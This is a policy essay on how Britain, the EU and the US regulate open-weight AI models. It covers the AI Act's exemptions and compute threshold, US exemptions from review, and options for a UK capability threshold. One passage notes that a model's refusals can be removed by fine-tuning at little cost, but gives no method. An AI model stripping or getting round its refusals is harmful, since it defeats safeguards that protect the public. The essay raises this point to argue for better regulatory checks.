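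The supply of open models is unreliable, but it isn't simply shrinking. OpenAI returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025, Mistral published Large 3 after keeping Medium 3 closed, and Moonshot still publishes its best model.

Depending on several developers helps only if they don't all stop releasing open models for the same reason. Suppose, using invented odds, that Alibaba, Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral each had a one-in-three chance of ending open releases within two years. If they decided independently, the chance of losing all four would be 1 in 81. Beijing has drafted export controls on AI, and if a single decision there governed both Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot, the chance would be 1 in 27. If all four responded to the same commercial pressure, it could be as high as 1 in 3. British buyers should therefore spread their choices across countries as well as companies.

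A grant could also, at little cost, require British firms to keep their training examples and tests in a form they can reuse on another model. This would protect the public's investment better than a promise from Meta, which Britain could not enforce.

### What the EU asks of open models

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Every developer must:

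- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give information to firms that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training material.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act exempts models under a free and open-source licence from this requirement, and from those to produce documentation and give information to other firms, provided the weights and basic facts about the design are public. Developers of these models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The summary gives researchers some information about models whose developers publish the weights but hide the data, although they can learn far less from it than from Apertus's full data.

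The European Commission defines open models strictly. Under its July 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if the developer charges for it, or if its licence bans commercial use or sets limits based on the number of users. Llama 2 would therefore not qualify, because its licence has a rule for companies with more than 700 million users.

The lifted duties apply again when a model poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses this risk. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply whether or not the developer publishes the weights, although protection from theft has little effect once anyone can download them.

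The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short to show whether the law has made open models safer or less common.

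The same six-operations rule gives a rough idea of which models the threshold catches.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Above the EU line? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing Institute's proposed model | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Lumen Sovereign, if trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V3 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Apertus, largest version | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

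DeepSeek built R1 on V3, so training the model that shook the American stock market took about a third of the computing that triggers the stricter rules. Computing used in training is easy to measure, but it becomes a worse guide to danger as training methods improve. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but it would probably need test results first, and the weights may already be public by then.

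Fine-tuning rarely makes a firm responsible for the whole model. Under the guidelines, a firm that alters a model takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing needed to train the original. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be more than 900,000 GPU-hours, nearly six times the British hackathon fund. This threshold helps small firms, but it misses one of the changes that matter most for safety, because someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of that computing.

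The EU also offers some evidence on Reynolds's fear that a country could lose access to models because of regulation. In 2024 Meta published versions of Llama 3.2 that could interpret images, but its licence gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use them. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation, and its main dispute was over training on Europeans' data. British users were given the right, although British data protection law is very similar. So a developer can respond to regulation by withholding permission to use even an open model. Europeans could still get the file, but a bank or hospital would not want to run it without a licence.

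### American encouragement

American policy has moved from monitoring open models to promoting them. In 2024 the telecommunications agency NTIA considered whether the government should restrict the weights of powerful models, monitor them or promote openness. It recommended no restriction "at this time", and that officials gather and evaluate evidence and remain able to act quickly if a specific risk appeared.

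President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 put more weight on encouraging open models. It argued that they could become global standards, so America should have leading ones built on American values. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models. It also proposed improving access to computing power for start-ups and academics, and helping small businesses adopt open models.

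By August 2026 the administration was reviewing new frontier models before release, but it reportedly exempted open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). If so, the government does not check these models even though, unlike closed models, they cannot be withdrawn after release. The exemption also gives a company that wants to avoid review a reason to publish its weights. The likely defence is that American open models are less capable than the best closed ones, as Amazon's Ergo was in December. But a capability test would address that better than exempting every American open model.

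An article in Tech Policy Press, an American policy magazine, argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks whether or not they publish the weights. It concedes that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models.

Britain benefits from American encouragement of open models without having to adopt the same policy. However, the American plan is meant to make other countries build on American technology. Britain gets the models for free but has little say over which ones are released next.

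### What the Commons committee asked for

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has called for much more AI law than Britain has now. In its November 2026 report, it proposes targeted legislation, a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The committee wants elected ministers, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks are acceptable.

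The committee warns that Chinese developers are publishing more and more open models, that these models are easy to adopt and hard to control after release, and that their low price could embed them throughout the British economy. It treats weak safeguards for irreversible release as a separate gap.

Several of the other gaps the committee identified affect open and closed models very differently. A power to halt a model could be used on a closed service at any time, but on an open model only before publication. Incident reporting works well when the developer can see what users do, but Moonshot cannot see what a hospital does with its own copy of Kimi. A law covering open models would therefore have to rely almost entirely on evidence of safety and independent checks before release.

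Reynolds rejected compulsory testing on 6 December. Constantin reports that he said proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials also fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Those terms could cover a service built on Kimi but not the model file, which is free, so Byrne's approach would make the British company offering the service responsible for meeting them.

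*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026) found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It said responsibility should sit with whoever can best prevent the harm. If a British firm adapts Qwen, the firm is much easier to hold legally responsible than Alibaba, even when the fault was already in Qwen.

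### Exemption, equal treatment or a threshold

The British firm that spent £1 million fine-tuning a model to check planning applications would earn £300,000 if it published the weights. Suppose it started from Qwen, and that a full set of safety tests and legal paperwork costs £150,000.

If a British law exempted open releases, the firm would pay nothing extra and would still need the same grant of a little over £700,000. But the exemption would also cover a British laboratory that published a model far more dangerous than any existing open one. Companies would also argue over the meaning of "open", as Meta has for years. The firm would still have to obey data protection law, and EU law if it offered the model in the EU.

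Equal treatment would raise the grant the firm needs to over £850,000 for a model that adds almost no danger. The firm also couldn't meet duties designed for closed services, such as withdrawing a faulty model from every user, and couldn't explain what Alibaba had trained Qwen on. It might keep the weights private and charge councils for access. The country would then lose most of the benefit of publication for very little gain in safety.

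A capability threshold would exempt the firm if it applied only to what the firm's work had added. If it applied to the finished model, it would cover any British firm that fine-tuned Kimi K3.1 Pro, even for planning, because Kimi is already good at hacking. A better rule would compare the new version with its public base model. The firm would declare the base model, the training data and whether the new version still refused dangerous requests. It would need independent tests only if it had trained the model on a hazardous subject, weakened its refusals or made it more capable in a dangerous field than existing open models.

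| Rule | Planning model built on Qwen | New British model more dangerous than any open one | Kimi, published from Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | No extra cost | Publishes without tests | Still available |
| Equal treatment | £150,000 of tests and paperwork | Must pass tests first | Still available |
| Capability threshold | A short declaration | Must pass tests first | Still available |

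Applying the threshold would take more expertise than applying the EU's count of operations, because somebody has to test for dangerous abilities and keep the limits up to date. AISI already does this kind of testing, though it is not a regulator. Firms could also make false declarations, so officials would need to check a sample.

Reynolds's objection is weakest against a threshold that covers only models first published from Britain. OpenAI and Anthropic would have no reason to withdraw their services because the rule would not apply to them, and people in Britain could still download Moonshot's weights. Such a law would apply to almost no models today, because no British developer is close to publishing a frontier model. Passing it now would impose little burden, and Cosine and any publicly funded laboratory would know what they had to prove before publishing one.
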